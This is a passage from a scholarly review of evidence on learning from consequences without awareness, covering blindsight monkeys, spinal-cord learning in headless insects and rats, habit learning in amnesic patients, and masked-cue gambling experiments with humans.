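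The monkeys got faster at finding the target area whether the rectangle appeared on their good side or their blind side. On the blind side, search times fell significantly in 12 of the 15 sessions analysed. In some blocks, Kato and colleagues left out the rectangle but still gave the juice, and the monkeys did not learn where the target was. The juice apparently came too late to strengthen the eye movement that had earned it, so the rectangle must have strengthened it.

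The monkeys learned an inefficient routine. They seldom looked straight at the target area from their starting point. They usually looked first at a nearby spot and then repeated the eye movement that had last triggered the rectangle, much as a gambler might repeat a gesture that happened to come before a win.

This is the most direct evidence from blindsight that behaviour can change because of a consequence the animal may not have consciously seen. It is too weak to support a comparison of learning on the two sides, because Kato and colleagues analysed 20 of 26 sessions on the good side but only 15 of 32 on the blind side, and the task was not equally difficult on both.

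They also looked for signs of whether the monkeys were aware of the rectangle. After it appeared on the good side, the monkeys tended to stop searching and look elsewhere. After it appeared on the blind side, they kept searching in and around the target area, as though they didn't know they had found it. This behaviour serves as something like a report, but a visible flash at the edge of the screen may also attract the eyes. Kato and colleagues conclude only that the monkeys were unaware of the rectangle or unsure about it.

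### Is some experience left?

A patient can be unsure about a stimulus and still be aware of it. *Unconscious knowledge* distinguishes type I blindsight, in which patients report no awareness of the stimulus, from type II, in which they report an awareness that isn't visual. To separate guesses from experience, Weiskrantz gave patients "commentary keys", which they pressed after each guess to report whether they had been aware of anything. An experimenter who asks only whether the patient saw the object could mistake type II for complete unawareness.

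Patients may also be cautious about saying they saw something. The cautious viewer described earlier had a sensitivity (d′) of 1 but reported seeing only 16 per cent of the pictures. If forced to choose which of two places contained the picture, that viewer would be right about 76 per cent of the time. On those two scores alone, a person with faint conscious vision and a high standard for reporting it would look like someone with blindsight.

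Blindsight is probably more than ordinary weak vision combined with a reluctance to say "yes". Kato and colleagues describe an earlier study by Masatoshi Yoshida and Tadashi Isa, who tested monkeys with the same kind of damage. The monkeys were less sensitive when indicating whether a target was present than when choosing where it was, even after the analysis separated sensitivity from willingness to respond. G.Y. shows a similar difference. These results don't show that nothing is experienced, because a faint experience might help more with one task than with the other.

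Some patients have visual experiences in the blind area. In *Blindsight and shape perception*, patients consciously saw the shape of an after-image there if it formed a good figure with a shape on the sighted side. They also saw illusory contours that ran across both sides. Brain damage can therefore abolish the experience of an isolated object but leave other kinds of visual experience intact.

Phillips raises a different doubt, about whether the remaining ability counts as perception. Some philosophers call any unconscious intake of usable information "unconscious perception". Phillips objects that taking in usable information doesn't show that people can unconsciously do the same kind of thing they do when they see consciously, which is the interesting claim. His objection matters much less for learning than for theories of perception. If the unseen rectangle trained the monkeys' eye movements,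 it did so whether or not the monkeys perceived it in Phillips's sense.

The monkeys did taste the juice, and the rectangle could train them only because they had learned that juice followed it. Their behaviour is therefore compatible with Dickinson and Balleine's theory that an animal must feel an outcome before it can value that outcome as a goal. Kato and colleagues did not run a devaluation test, so the monkeys may have learned either a habit or a goal-directed action.

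## Learning in the spinal cord, in habituation and in dense amnesia

A monkey with blindsight may not see the flash that trains its eye movements, but it is awake and tastes the juice. Researchers have gone much further by training the legs of headless insects, and the hind legs of rats whose spinal cords they had cut so that signals from those legs could not reach the brain. Dense amnesia is a less drastic case. People with it form almost no new memories that they can recall, so they know what is happening while they learn but can't say later what they have learned. These cases are all relevant to whether consequences can change behaviour without awareness, but habituation, the simplest learning found in a severed spinal cord, does not depend on consequences.

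### Habituation

When a bell rings, a cat turns its head towards the sound. If the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less and less and may eventually stop. This decline is called habituation and is unrelated to forming a habit. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* adds that if a mouse runs past, the cat may turn towards the next ring. The bell still produces the same electrical activity at the first relay in the cat's auditory system, so its ears have not become less sensitive.

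Richard Thompson and William Spencer wrote the classic description of habituation in 1966. According to the summary in Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, the response usually falls steeply at first and then levels off. It recovers if the stimulus stops for a while, but falls faster each time the series of stimuli is repeated. It also falls faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak. The effect of weak stimuli is further evidence against tiredness as the explanation, since a strong stimulus should tire a reflex more. Rankin, Abrams and colleagues revised the description in *Habituation Revisited* (2008).

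Thompson and Spencer studied the reflex that pulls a cat's leg away from a shock to the skin. The reflex still habituated after they cut the spinal cord so that the brain could not influence it. Habituation therefore doesn't require awareness of the stimulus, unless a severed spinal cord has some awareness of its own.

The cat's head-turning could decline in the same way whether the cat was habituating or learning that turning brings nothing. Suppose the response loses a fifth of its strength with every ring, going from 100 to 80, 64 and 51. Under the update rule given earlier, the stored value of a lever press falls in the same proportions if the presses stop bringing food. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change what follows the response. If food followed each press, the value would rise again. Habituation depends on how often the stimulus has occurred, how strong it was and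 how long the gaps were, and the response fades whatever it brings about, so habituation is learning but not consequence-guided action. If someone fed the cat each time it turned its head, the cat might well keep turning, but that would be instrumental conditioning counteracting habituation.

Habituation can involve more than a weakening reflex. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that it is sometimes specific to the place where it happened, which means that the animal has associated the stimulus with its surroundings. But this isn't learning from consequences, because the animal's response produces neither the stimulus nor the surroundings.

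### Noticing what is new

The cat's head turn is part of the orienting response to new things, which also includes changes in skin conductance and in the brain's electrical activity. The Soviet physiologist Evgeny Sokolov proposed that a repeated stimulus builds a "neuronal model" of itself in the brain. *Orienting Reflex Habituation* explains that the brain compares each new stimulus with this model. The response grows with the mismatch, and a stimulus that matches the model produces no response.

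Sokolov's best evidence came from stimuli that became weaker or shorter. After people had stopped responding to a tone, a quieter one brought the response back. If they had stopped because their nervous systems were fatigued, the quieter tone should have had even less effect. A tone that ended early also brought the response back, at the moment when the sound should have continued. People were responding to a silence, so something in them must have predicted the sound.

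Detecting a mismatch between what was predicted and what happened may help to bring something into awareness, but it isn't enough by itself. Someone who has stopped noticing the steady hum of a fridge notices when it switches off, but the brain can also register a mismatch in someone who notices nothing. *Automatic Sensory Predictions* reports that the brain's responses to unexpected sounds occur in various states of consciousness, although their presence and form have been linked to how much awareness a patient retains or recovers. People can also stay aware of what they predict, as when they listen closely to a perfectly regular tone, so the orienting response is not a measure of awareness.

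Things other than novelty can also produce an orienting response. *The orienting response, and future directions of its development* distinguishes involuntary from voluntary responses, and lists verbal instructions and reinforcement among the things that can activate the orienting response. A healthy person who has stopped responding to a tone will usually respond again if asked to count the tones. Evgenia Homskaya, who worked with Luria, found that patients with frontal damage understood the instruction, but it often failed to revive or sustain their response as it did in patients with damage further back. Robert Knight later found that patients with prefrontal damage also had a weaker electrical response to unexpected sounds they hadn't been asked to attend to.

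Luria and his colleagues had linked this loss to Zav.'s failure to use her mistakes. A mistake is a mismatch between what a person intended and what happened, and if it doesn't produce the usual reaction, it may not affect what the person does next. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is that the two problems occur in the same patients. The loss doesn't imply that the patients were unaware of the sounds, since a person can hear a tone without a change in skin conductance.

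### Training a leg without a brain

Habituation in the spinal cord shows that simple learning is possible without a brain. Learning from consequences also requires that an animal's movements affect what happens to it. In *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects* (1962), Horridge suspended headless cockroaches and locusts so that one leg received repeated shocks while its foot was below a certain height. Over about half an hour, the insects kept the leg raised for longer and longer periods, and so received fewer shocks.

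Shocks alone might make an insect lift its leg, so Horridge wired a second insect to the first as a yoked control. Whenever the first insect's foot dropped, both got a shock, wherever the second one's foot was. Only the first insect could prevent the shocks by keeping its foot up. After 40 to 45 minutes, Horridge separated the pair and let each insect's own leg control its shocks. The insects that had controlled the shocks during training then received fewer than their partners, especially at first. He found much the same when he trained one leg and tested another on a different segment of the body.

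Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, used rats in a similar way. After cutting the spinal cord, they shocked one group on a hind leg whenever the leg was extended, and gave a yoked group the same shocks regardless of leg position. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) describes the apparatus. The rat rests in an opaque tube with its hind legs hanging out. When an electrode taped to its paw touches salt water below, it completes a circuit, and the shock makes the leg bend, which lifts the electrode out. The rat is awake but feels no pain from the shocks, because the sensory pathways to its brain have been cut.

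Rats in control of the shocks held the leg up for longer and longer over 30 minutes, but the yoked rats did not. When both groups then had control, the first group relearned faster than rats that had never been shocked, while the formerly yoked rats failed to learn. The yoked rats had bent the leg more often than the others, so they had plenty of chances to find out what worked.

### What is wrong with the yoked control

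Russell Church showed in 1964 that the yoked control can produce a difference between two animals even when neither has learned anything. He and Lerner later applied this argument to experiments on headless cockroaches.

In a hypothetical pair of mechanical legs, a shock lifts both, and each then takes either 1 or 3 seconds to fall, at random. The master leg gets a shock as soon as it touches the water, so it spends no time there. The yoked leg gets a shock only when the master does. If the yoked leg takes 1 second to fall and the master takes 3, the yoked leg sits in the water for 2 seconds. In the other three combinations it spends no time there. It therefore spends an average of 0.5 seconds in the water out of an average cycle of 2 seconds, or a quarter of its time. The master appears to have learned to avoid the water, although both legs work in the same way and neither has changed.

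Grau and his colleagues responded by measuring how long each flexion lasted. The mechanical master's flexions average 2 seconds in both the first minute and the thirtieth, so the model can't explain flexions that get longer with training. The researchers did see purely mechanical behaviour when the shocks were very strong and habituation when they were very weak, with learning only at intermediate strengths.

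They also tested whether timing mattered. The rats didn't learn when the shock started 100 milliseconds after the foot touched the water and stopped 100 milliseconds after it left. Delaying only the start disrupted learning, whereas delaying only the end made no difference. The rats apparently learned because the shock started when the leg dropped, which makes this a form of punishment rather than escape learning. These results are hard to explain unless the relation between the leg's position and the shock had some effect on the spinal cord.

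The evidence from insects is less certain. Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, trained headless cockroaches to lift a leg and retrained them up to three hours later. Those retrained within 30 minutes received fewer shocks than in their first training, but differences in leg position were enough to explain the improvement without memory. Their legs had not yet sunk back to where they started, and the task is easier for an insect whose leg is already raised.

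To avoid this problem, Willner also trained cockroaches to lower the leg. They learned, but when he retrained them 15 minutes later they did no better than before. In a third experiment, he switched insects from lowering to lifting. Those switched immediately received an average of 128 shocks, compared with 68 for those switched after 15 minutes. The insects may therefore have briefly remembered the old response, and this memory may have interfered with the new one. Willner thought it safest to keep an open mind about whether they had learned at all. They could apparently learn whichever response was required, lifting or lowering, but the longer shocks he used for the lowering task tended to push the leg down by themselves.

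Research on mice provides better evidence of lasting memory. According to RIKEN's *brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, Aya Takeoka and her colleagues found that a mouse's hind legs learned to stay up within ten minutes without input from the brain, while yoked legs did not. The next day, the trained legs reached the safe position faster than they had the first time. When the researchers silenced one group of spinal neurons on the second day, the mice behaved as if they had never been trained. This suggests that the improvement was not just due to a leg stuck in a raised position, which could produce some of it. Silencing a different group of neurons prevented the initial learning.

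The experiments show that a shock can change what the leg does. They give no reason to think that the spinal cord feels anything, although RIKEN describes it as associating leg position with "an unpleasant feeling".

### What the leg has learned

The spinal experiments nearly meet this report's definition of consequence-guided action, since the legs changed position because of the consequences of their earlier positions. It is less clear whether a sagging leg counts as acting. Grau and his colleagues suggest that the spinal cord registers the leg's position from signals in the muscles and joints. After enough shocks in the same position, those signals may start to trigger a flexion by themselves, slowing the leg as it nears the position where shocks occur. The leg's position would then work like the bell in Pavlov's experiments. Gravity lowers the leg in these experiments, but they expect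 the same result if a therapist or a machine moved it.

On this account the cord needs only a regular link between a leg position and a shock. It doesn't need to represent the movement as something it did, or the shock as something it caused. Grau and colleagues call the learning instrumental because it depends on the relation between response and outcome, but they reserve the term "operant" for behaviour that is less tied to reflexes. They say they can't use the same shock to train the leg to bend or straighten as they choose, or use a variety of rewards to strengthen one movement.

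Sherman, Hoehler and Buerger (1982), in *Instrumental avoidance conditioning of increased leg lowering in the spinal rat*, reported that rats with severed spinal cords could learn to lower a leg. If so, the cord can do more than strengthen the reflex that pulls a leg up. But they trained only five pairs of rats, plus three pairs that had lost the lower part of the cord, and relied on the yoked design that Church had criticised. Even if the result is right, learning to raise or lower a leg falls far short of what a rat does when it stops pressing a lever because it no longer wants the food pellets.

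Part of the memory may not be in the spinal cord. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024), in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, report that after 30 minutes of training, the leg stayed bent even when their laboratory numbed the cord, cut the nerve to the muscle or removed the relevant stretch of cord. Cutting the nerve before training prevented learning, so the cord was needed to acquire the response. But training had also strengthened the junction between nerve and muscle, and that was apparently enough to keep the leg up. In Takeoka's mice, recall a day later depended on spinal neurons, so holding a position at the end of a session and returning to it the next day may have different causes.

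Sceptics accept that the spinal cord is sensitive to such relations but deny that it truly learns, because it only modifies an existing reflex. Grau and colleagues reply that the same is often true of learning in intact animals. A supposedly neutral tone often produces a slight blink before anyone pairs it with a puff of air to the eye, and rats have natural tendencies that help them learn to press levers. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reserve the word "learning" for brains, but it doesn't show that the spinal rat's behaviour is goal-directed. Grau and colleagues themselves distinguish habits from goal-directed responses.

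Spinal learning therefore refutes the broad claim that consequences can change behaviour only if the animal is aware of them, provided a severed cord isn't itself conscious. Nobody can test that directly, because the cord can't report anything. But anyone who thinks it is conscious would have to say the same of many simple mechanisms.

### Choosing correctly without remembering why

People with dense amnesia can learn something much closer to an ordinary choice. In a task called concurrent discrimination, the experimenter shows a fixed set of object pairs, one pair at a time, and the same object in each pair is always correct. *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task*, by Hood, Postle and Corkin, reports that researchers believe monkeys learn this task slowly and automatically, as a habit. Healthy people memorise the answers. Earlier studies of amnesic patients were inconclusive,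 perhaps because patients with milder amnesia could memorise a little too.

In *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness*, Bayley, Frascino and Squire (2005) tested two men, E.P. and G.P., who could not form new conscious memories. Encephalitis had destroyed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of their brains, including the hippocampus. The task used eight pairs of objects. Each session had 40 trials, and the men found out after every choice whether it was right.

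Healthy people learned the eight pairs within a session or two. E.P. and G.P. began at about chance and improved gradually, E.P. over 36 sessions in 18 weeks (1,440 trials) and G.P. over 28 sessions in 14 weeks (1,120 trials). By the end they chose correctly on roughly 85 to 95 per cent of trials. Someone guessing would get 34 or more right out of 40 (85 per cent) only about once in 240,000 sessions, so two patients are enough to show that this kind of learning can happen, though not how common it is.

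At the start of each session, neither man could describe the task, the instructions or the objects. After months of practice, they picked the right objects even though the test seemed new to them. When asked how he was doing it, E.P. pointed to his head and said that it was in there somehow and his hand went for it.

Bayley and colleagues then put all 16 objects on the table together and asked the men to sort the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Healthy people found this very easy. E.P. and G.P. did no better than chance, yet they chose well again when the objects were back in their pairs.

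The men could have sorted the objects easily if they had stored a value for each one, say 1 for the correct objects and 0 for the rest, and could consult those values. They may instead have learned a response to each pair as a whole, such as reaching for the red cup when it stands beside the key. Or they may have stored a value for each object that could guide their reaching in a familiar situation but was not available for a different task. Either would explain why their performance collapsed when the task changed.

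Bayley and colleagues call this habit learning because it was slow, automatic and rigid. But they ran no devaluation test, so the experiment doesn't establish habit in the stricter sense.

### What the amnesic patients were unaware of

Researchers have often taken learning by amnesic patients as evidence of learning without awareness. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* argues that this inference can be circular. If a task counts as unconscious because amnesic patients can do it, their success can't show that they did it unconsciously. The paper also notes that conscious and unconscious learning can operate together on the same task.

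Bayley and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they asked the men what they knew. The question at the start of each session was not very sensitive, since the objects were out of sight and people recognise much more than they can recall. The sorting test was better because all the objects were in view. But the same test serves as evidence both that the men had no conscious knowledge and that their knowledge was inflexible. A critic could say that they had a faint conscious sense of which object was right, which only the familiar pairs could bring out. E.P.'s remark about his hand suggests that he may have felt drawn to an object, even if he had no idea why.

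The men clearly lacked contingency awareness that they could report from one session to the next. But they were awake, understood the instructions each time they heard them, saw the objects and knew whether each choice had been right. They may even have remembered the last result for a few seconds. The experiment is strong evidence that people can still be guided by outcomes they no longer remember, but it can't show that those outcomes would have had any effect if the men had been unaware of them when they happened.

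The medial temporal lobe helps people recall past events consciously, and it also helps them link memories and use them in new situations. E.P. and G.P. had lost both abilities to the same damage, so their rigid choices could have come from losing the second, whatever part awareness normally plays. The contrast with healthy people, who can sort the objects at a glance, therefore doesn't show that conscious knowledge is what makes learning flexible.

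## Learning from rewards that unseen cues predict

E.P. and G.P. forgot the objects between sessions, but they saw them each time they chose. Researchers usually test whether people can learn what a cue predicts without seeing it by masking the cue. In 2008 one such experiment seemed to show that people could learn when to gamble from symbols they never consciously saw. Later experiments with stricter checks have failed to find such learning, and in one of them masked symbols did not even trigger responses that people had already practised. The researchers who ran these later experiments conclude that people need to be aware of a cue to act on it. However, a mask can destroy the information about a symbol as well as the experience of seeing it, so either loss could explain the failures.

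### A gamble on a hidden symbol

For *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Mathias Pessiglione and his colleagues had 20 people play for money in a brain scanner. On each trial, an abstract symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two patterned masks. The player then took a risk or played safe. The risky response was pressing a button for some players and holding back for others. After a risky response, one symbol brought £1, another cost £1 and a third brought nothing. The players saw the result clearly and knew it depended on a symbol they wouldn't see. The researchers encouraged them to follow their intuition.

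Each session had 120 trials and three new symbols, or 40 trials per symbol if all three appeared equally often. On average, players won £24.30 of the £40 on offer and lost £16.80 of the £40 at risk, which left them £7.50 ahead. Someone who always gambled, or gambled at random, would have made nothing. By the end, 63 per cent of the players' choices were correct, a level they had reached about halfway through. Pessiglione and colleagues would have expected near-perfect play after a trial or two if the symbols had been visible.

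Afterwards the players saw the symbols without masks. Nobody recognised any of them, but on average the players liked the winning symbols better than the losing ones. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain structure involved in reward, tracked the learned value of the hidden symbol and then, when the result appeared, the prediction error. The analysis used a model that works like the update rule for lever presses, with one stored value for each symbol.

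### How well hidden were the symbols?

To check that the symbols were invisible, the researchers showed players two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked whether they were the same or different. Players were right 48 per cent of the time, and their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.08, so they did no better than guessing.

This test is useful because it never shows players what to look for, but it is harder than the game. Suppose someone can tell a winning symbol from a losing one 63 per cent of the time, about as well as the players were choosing by the end. To judge correctly whether two symbols match, that person must identify both correctly or get both wrong. The chance of this is 0.63² + 0.37², or about 53 per cent. Over 120 trials, nearly nine in ten people with that ability would have scores that could not be distinguished from guessing. The group's average had a standard error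 of 3 percentage points, so it is just compatible with a true score of 53 per cent.

Two further players could describe parts of the symbols, scored above chance on the visibility test and won unusually large amounts. Pessiglione and colleagues left them out, but these two players' winnings show how useful a glimpse of the symbols can be. Among the remaining 20 players, those who did better on the visibility test did not win significantly more (r = 0.26), though the group is too small to rule out a moderate relation.

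Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, got a similar result with arrows. They flashed an arrow for 10 milliseconds above or below the centre of the screen, then covered it with a shape whose cut-out fitted the arrow's outline. If the arrow pointed one way, accepting a gamble would win; if it pointed the other way, accepting would lose. Towards the end, people accepted the gamble on about 65 per cent of winning trials and 40 per cent of losing ones. In a second experiment, an oval flashed on the opposite side of the screen just before the arrow and drew people's attention away from it. These people showed no learning (d′ = −0.02, compared with 0.45 in the first experiment).

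Mastropasqua and Turatto conclude that this kind of learning needs attention but not awareness. They acknowledge that the distraction may instead have made the mask more effective, but they think this unlikely because attention normally affects this type of masking only when the mask appears later than it did in their experiment.

Their evidence that people were unaware of the arrows is also open to doubt. They tested visibility after the learning task and then excluded the seven people who had seen the arrows, which can cause regression to the mean. Everyone also knew in advance that an arrow would point left or right, so even the faintest hint of its direction would have helped. If some people did get such hints, the experiments may show only that people glimpse things more easily when they attend to them.

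### The effect disappears

Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (*Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, 2018) tested 29 people on a similar game at four levels of visibility. They masked pictures of everyday objects and added visual noise, adjusted for each person and picture. When people could identify a picture about half the time, they gambled on 87 per cent of winning trials and 27 per cent of losing ones. With more noise the figures were 67 and 36 per cent, and with the most noise 50 and 41 per cent. The last difference was not significant (p = 0.14), but that alone doesn't show that nobody learned.

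Reber and colleagues therefore used each person's results at all four levels to estimate how well that person would learn from invisible pictures. The average estimate was a d′ of −0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.3, which excludes the 0.45 that Mastropasqua and Turatto had found. Reber and colleagues also criticise the 2008 experiment for using more trials and a more lenient significance test to detect learning than to detect awareness.

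Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, considered whether the delay between symbol and reward was preventing learning. They ran one experiment with masks and another in which a flashing pattern shown to one eye kept people from consciously seeing the image shown to the other. In the second, the symbol could stay on while people responded and got their reward, which was something appetising instead of money. People failed to learn in both experiments.

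These researchers use Bayes factors to distinguish an absence of learning from a lack of data. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect of roughly the expected size with how well they fit no effect. By convention, a value above 3 supports the effect, a value below 1/3 supports its absence, and values in between are inconclusive.

Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, applied this to another masked game and recorded players' heartbeats. After every trial, players said whether the symbol had been symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer. The researchers counted them as aware on trials where they were right and had even a hunch. On the remaining trials, learning d′ was 0.07 across the 27 people analysed. The Bayes factor was 0.27, which means the data were nearly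 four times as likely if nobody had learned as if they had.

The heart normally slows more after a loss that signals a mistake than after a win. On aware trials, the interval between beats was about 23 milliseconds longer after a loss than after a win. On unaware trials, the difference was about 1 millisecond (Bayes factor 0.16), although players saw the results equally clearly. So the extra slowing probably doesn't come from just seeing a loss. Skora and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between what players expected and what they got, and players could not form an expectation from a symbol that had acquired no value. The comparison is imperfect because players' choices on aware trials gave no clear evidence of learning either (Bayes factor 0.95).

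Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) ran a registered replication of the 2008 experiment, committing to a plan before collecting data. Their plan, described in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, was to follow the original design and, if the effect appeared, add a version with improved methods. An online atlas of replications lists this attempt to repeat *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* as a failure that produced evidence against unconscious learning.

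### Known symbols behind a mask

Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested whether people need to see a cue only while they learn about it or also when they respond to it later. With a pair of symbols in plain view, people learned to press a key for one and hold back for the other, and they did this very well (d′ = 2.90). When the task continued with the same symbols masked, the average d′ fell to −0.26, with a Bayes factor of 0.08 for any remaining ability. People learned nothing about a pair of symbols that had been masked from the start.

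The players still responded to results, however. In the last phase with symbols they had never seen, they repeated their choice 60 per cent of the time after a win and about 49 per cent after a loss. Visible wins apparently influenced the next choice, but this didn't help the players because the next symbol was random.

Skora and colleagues wondered whether longer practice would help. A habit needs only a link between the symbol and a movement, so it seems the learned behaviour most likely to run without awareness of its cue. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) tested whether it can in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*.

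People trained on four symbols, each of which always led to one of two ice creams, a Solero or a Cornetto. With one pair of symbols, taking a Solero earned a point and taking a Cornetto lost one. With the other pair, it was the reverse. People could press a key to take the ice cream or let the symbol pass. After 400 trials, they were almost perfect.

At test, all four symbols appeared together and only one ice cream was worth collecting. The trained response was still right for two symbols. People had to reverse it for the other two, taking when they saw the symbol that had gained value and passing when they saw the one that had lost value. They no longer got feedback, as in devaluation tests with rats. The same people did the test with and without masks, and the unmasked symbols were also brief and just as faint as the masked ones.

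Höhmann and colleagues recruited 100 people and kept 75, after excluding two who did not meet the entry requirements, five who responded too rarely and 18 who were aware of too many masked symbols. The table shows how often the remaining people took the ice cream, calculated from their accuracy scores. It describes the version of the test in which only the Solero was worth collecting, but the percentages are averages over both versions.

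| What people learned | Right response at test | Taken, symbol visible | Taken, symbol masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take (brings Solero) | Take | 86% | 46% |
| Pass (brings Cornetto) | Pass | 14% | 44% |
| Pass (brings Solero) | Take | 54% | 44% |
| Take (brings Cornetto) | Pass | 33% | 44% |

People would take the ice cream in the first and last rows if they acted purely from habit, and in the first and third if they acted purely on current goals. When the symbols were visible, their choices showed some of both, and the old response clearly interfered with the new goal. When the symbols were masked, they took the ice cream about 45 per cent of the time, whichever symbol appeared. The two comparisons designed to detect habit gave Bayes factors of 0.27 and 0.19, both favouring no effect.

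It's less certain that the errors with visible symbols came from habit. People had 600 milliseconds to respond, and someone who couldn't remember in time which ice cream a symbol brought might well fall back on the trained response. This hardly matters for the masked test, because everyone had a well-practised response to each symbol, whether or not it was a habit, and the masked symbols did not noticeably trigger it.

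Höhmann and colleagues suggest that a person may need to be aware of the cue, but that the response it triggers may run without thought, as when the commuter joins the queue at the kiosk out of habit.

### Visible cues with a hidden meaning

Experimenters can also keep people unaware without masking, by showing a cue clearly but making its relation to reward too complicated to work out. People then lack only contingency awareness.

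Jurchiș (2023) used strings of letters such as VVTRVM, each of which followed one of two sets of rules known as artificial grammars. On each trial, people memorised a string and then picked it out from a pair. If they picked correctly and the string followed one particular grammar, they won a point and saw a pleasant picture. Nobody told them about the grammars. They later saw pairs of new strings, one from each grammar, and had to choose the one more likely to bring a reward. After each choice they said whether they had guessed, followed a feeling they couldn't explain, or used a rule or a memory.

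The 211 people analysed tended to choose correctly when they reported relying on an unexplained feeling. Both strings in each training pair had followed the same grammar, so people had never won anything by choosing one grammar over the other. They were applying what they had learned about reward to a new kind of choice.

These choices were partly conscious. People saw the letters, wanted the reward and consciously felt that one string was the better choice, but they could not report why. Someone who had noticed a single promising pair of letters might still describe the choice as intuition. Even so, this is better evidence than the early card-game studies offered, because people reported the basis of each choice straight after making it.

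People sometimes fail to learn about visible cues when they don't know the rule. In the experiments in *Value-modulated attentional capture depends on awareness* (Garre-Frutos, Lupiáñez and Vadillo, 2025), people searched for a diamond among circles and earned more points the faster they responded. One of the circles was often coloured. One colour multiplied the points for that trial by ten, although looking at the coloured circle could only slow people down. Earlier studies had found that high-reward colours distract people more than low-reward ones, and many researchers took this for a form of unconscious learning.

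In the first experiment, the high-reward colour slowed responses by only about 1 millisecond more than the low-reward colour among 82 people who had not been told what the colours meant. In a second experiment with 162 people, the difference was 15 milliseconds among those who knew the rule in advance and 4 among those who didn't. The Bayes factor strongly favoured an effect in the informed group (399) and weakly favoured its absence in the other (about 0.3). Garre-Frutos and colleagues also combined 59 results from earlier research. The effect was much larger when participants were informed. When they weren't, it was small, and one statistical method supported it but another did not.

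Knowing the rule therefore made people worse at the task, because it made a useless colour more distracting. Garre-Frutos and colleagues suggest that the knowledge acts indirectly, because people who know what a colour means start to pay attention to colour, and this attention allows them to learn. If so, someone who paid attention to colour for another reason might learn without knowing the rule. The patients with neglect who drifted towards the richer side of a search display had at least been paying attention to where things were.

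Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, found the opposite mismatch, in which people know the rule but also learn something else. They had 504 people choose between two colours, each with its own slowly changing chance of a reward. The colours swapped sides at random. One version used a story in which a wizard was buying leaves of certain colours and the wind determined where they landed. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting.

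Ben-Artzi and colleagues then looked at trials with two new colours, where the last result gave no information about either. With the story, people chose the same side as before 47 per cent of the time after a reward and 44 per cent after no reward. Without it, the figures were 48 and 43 per cent. The effect is small, but people who showed more of it made worse choices and earned less.

Another group of 158 people played on three consecutive days, and the last reward influenced their choice of side more on the third day than on the first, so practice did not remove the effect. When the researchers made location matter and colour irrelevant, people credited colour with the rewards instead. People with lower working memory capacity tended to do this more.

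People would behave this way if they stored a value for each side and updated it after every reward, whether or not the side had caused the reward. Ben-Artzi and colleagues did not ask people whether they noticed themselves favouring a side, so their experiments don't show that the influence was unconscious. They do show that a reward can change what people do next even when they explicitly believe the change won't help. That counts against theories in which people learn from consequences only by forming conscious beliefs about what leads to what.

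### What a mask takes away

People can learn at least some relations between visible cues and rewards without being able to state them, but they seem to learn nothing about masked cues. This may be because learning requires awareness of the cue, or because masking leaves too little information to learn from.

A rough calculation shows how serious the second possibility is. Suppose that after masking, some signal in the brain still identifies the symbol correctly 55 per cent of the time. A gamble made when this signal indicates the winning symbol would win £1 55 per cent of the time and lose £1 otherwise, for an average gain of 10p. Over 60 such trials, luck would typically shift the average by about 13p in either direction, so even a perfect learner could not be confident that gambling was worthwhile. Even if the learner were told which symbol wins, it would choose correctly only 55 per cent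 of the time, a d′ of 0.25.

The published Bayes factors can't rule out a small learning effect. In the heartbeat study, Skora and colleagues expected a d′ of about 0.7, the size of the original effect. They report that their data support the absence of learning only if the expected effect is at least 0.6. With an expected effect of 0.25, the same figures give a Bayes factor of roughly 0.7, which favours neither learning nor its absence. The experiments do contradict the claim that people learn from masked symbols as well as the 2008 players appeared to.

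The habit test has the same limitation. With visible symbols, the trained response changed accuracy by 20 and 32 percentage points. If the masked signal were correct 55 per cent of the time, those differences would shrink to about 2 and 3 points. With masked symbols, the differences were 1 point in the wrong direction and 2 points in the right one, each with a standard error of about 2.

Removing aware trials adds to the difficulty. A symbol that registers strongly is more likely to give the player a hunch, and the researchers discard trials with correct hunches. This is the right way to exclude conscious influences, but it also removes the trials on which an unconscious process would have received the strongest signal.

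Skora and colleagues have two replies. First, they showed the symbols for much longer than Pessiglione's team had, typically 150 to 300 milliseconds, and adjusted the time until people said they were guessing. That should leave people with more information than a display on which they can't beat chance. Second, other researchers have found that people can learn to associate a similarly masked picture with a sound, and that a similarly masked stop signal can slow or cancel a response.

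These replies make it less likely that the masks blocked all processing of the symbols. But the successes came from other tasks, often with other stimuli, and nobody has shown that the symbols in the failed learning experiments affected the same players in some simpler way. Höhmann and colleagues accept that their own test may not have been sensitive enough, and suggest using brain scans or bodily measures to find out how far the masked symbols were processed.

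Unconscious learning could also be slow. Participants in the heartbeat study had 120 trials, far less practice than E.P. or the monkeys with blindsight. Skora and colleagues suggest using more trials or letting people sleep between sessions. But a weak signal, unlike slow learning, can explain why symbols that people had already learned about in plain view stopped having an effect when masked.

### The argument from integration

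Most of these researchers prefer an explanation based on workspace theories of consciousness. According to these theories, many specialised brain processes handle information locally and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when long-lasting exchanges between distant regions make it widely available across the brain. Unconscious activity fades quickly and doesn't spread far.

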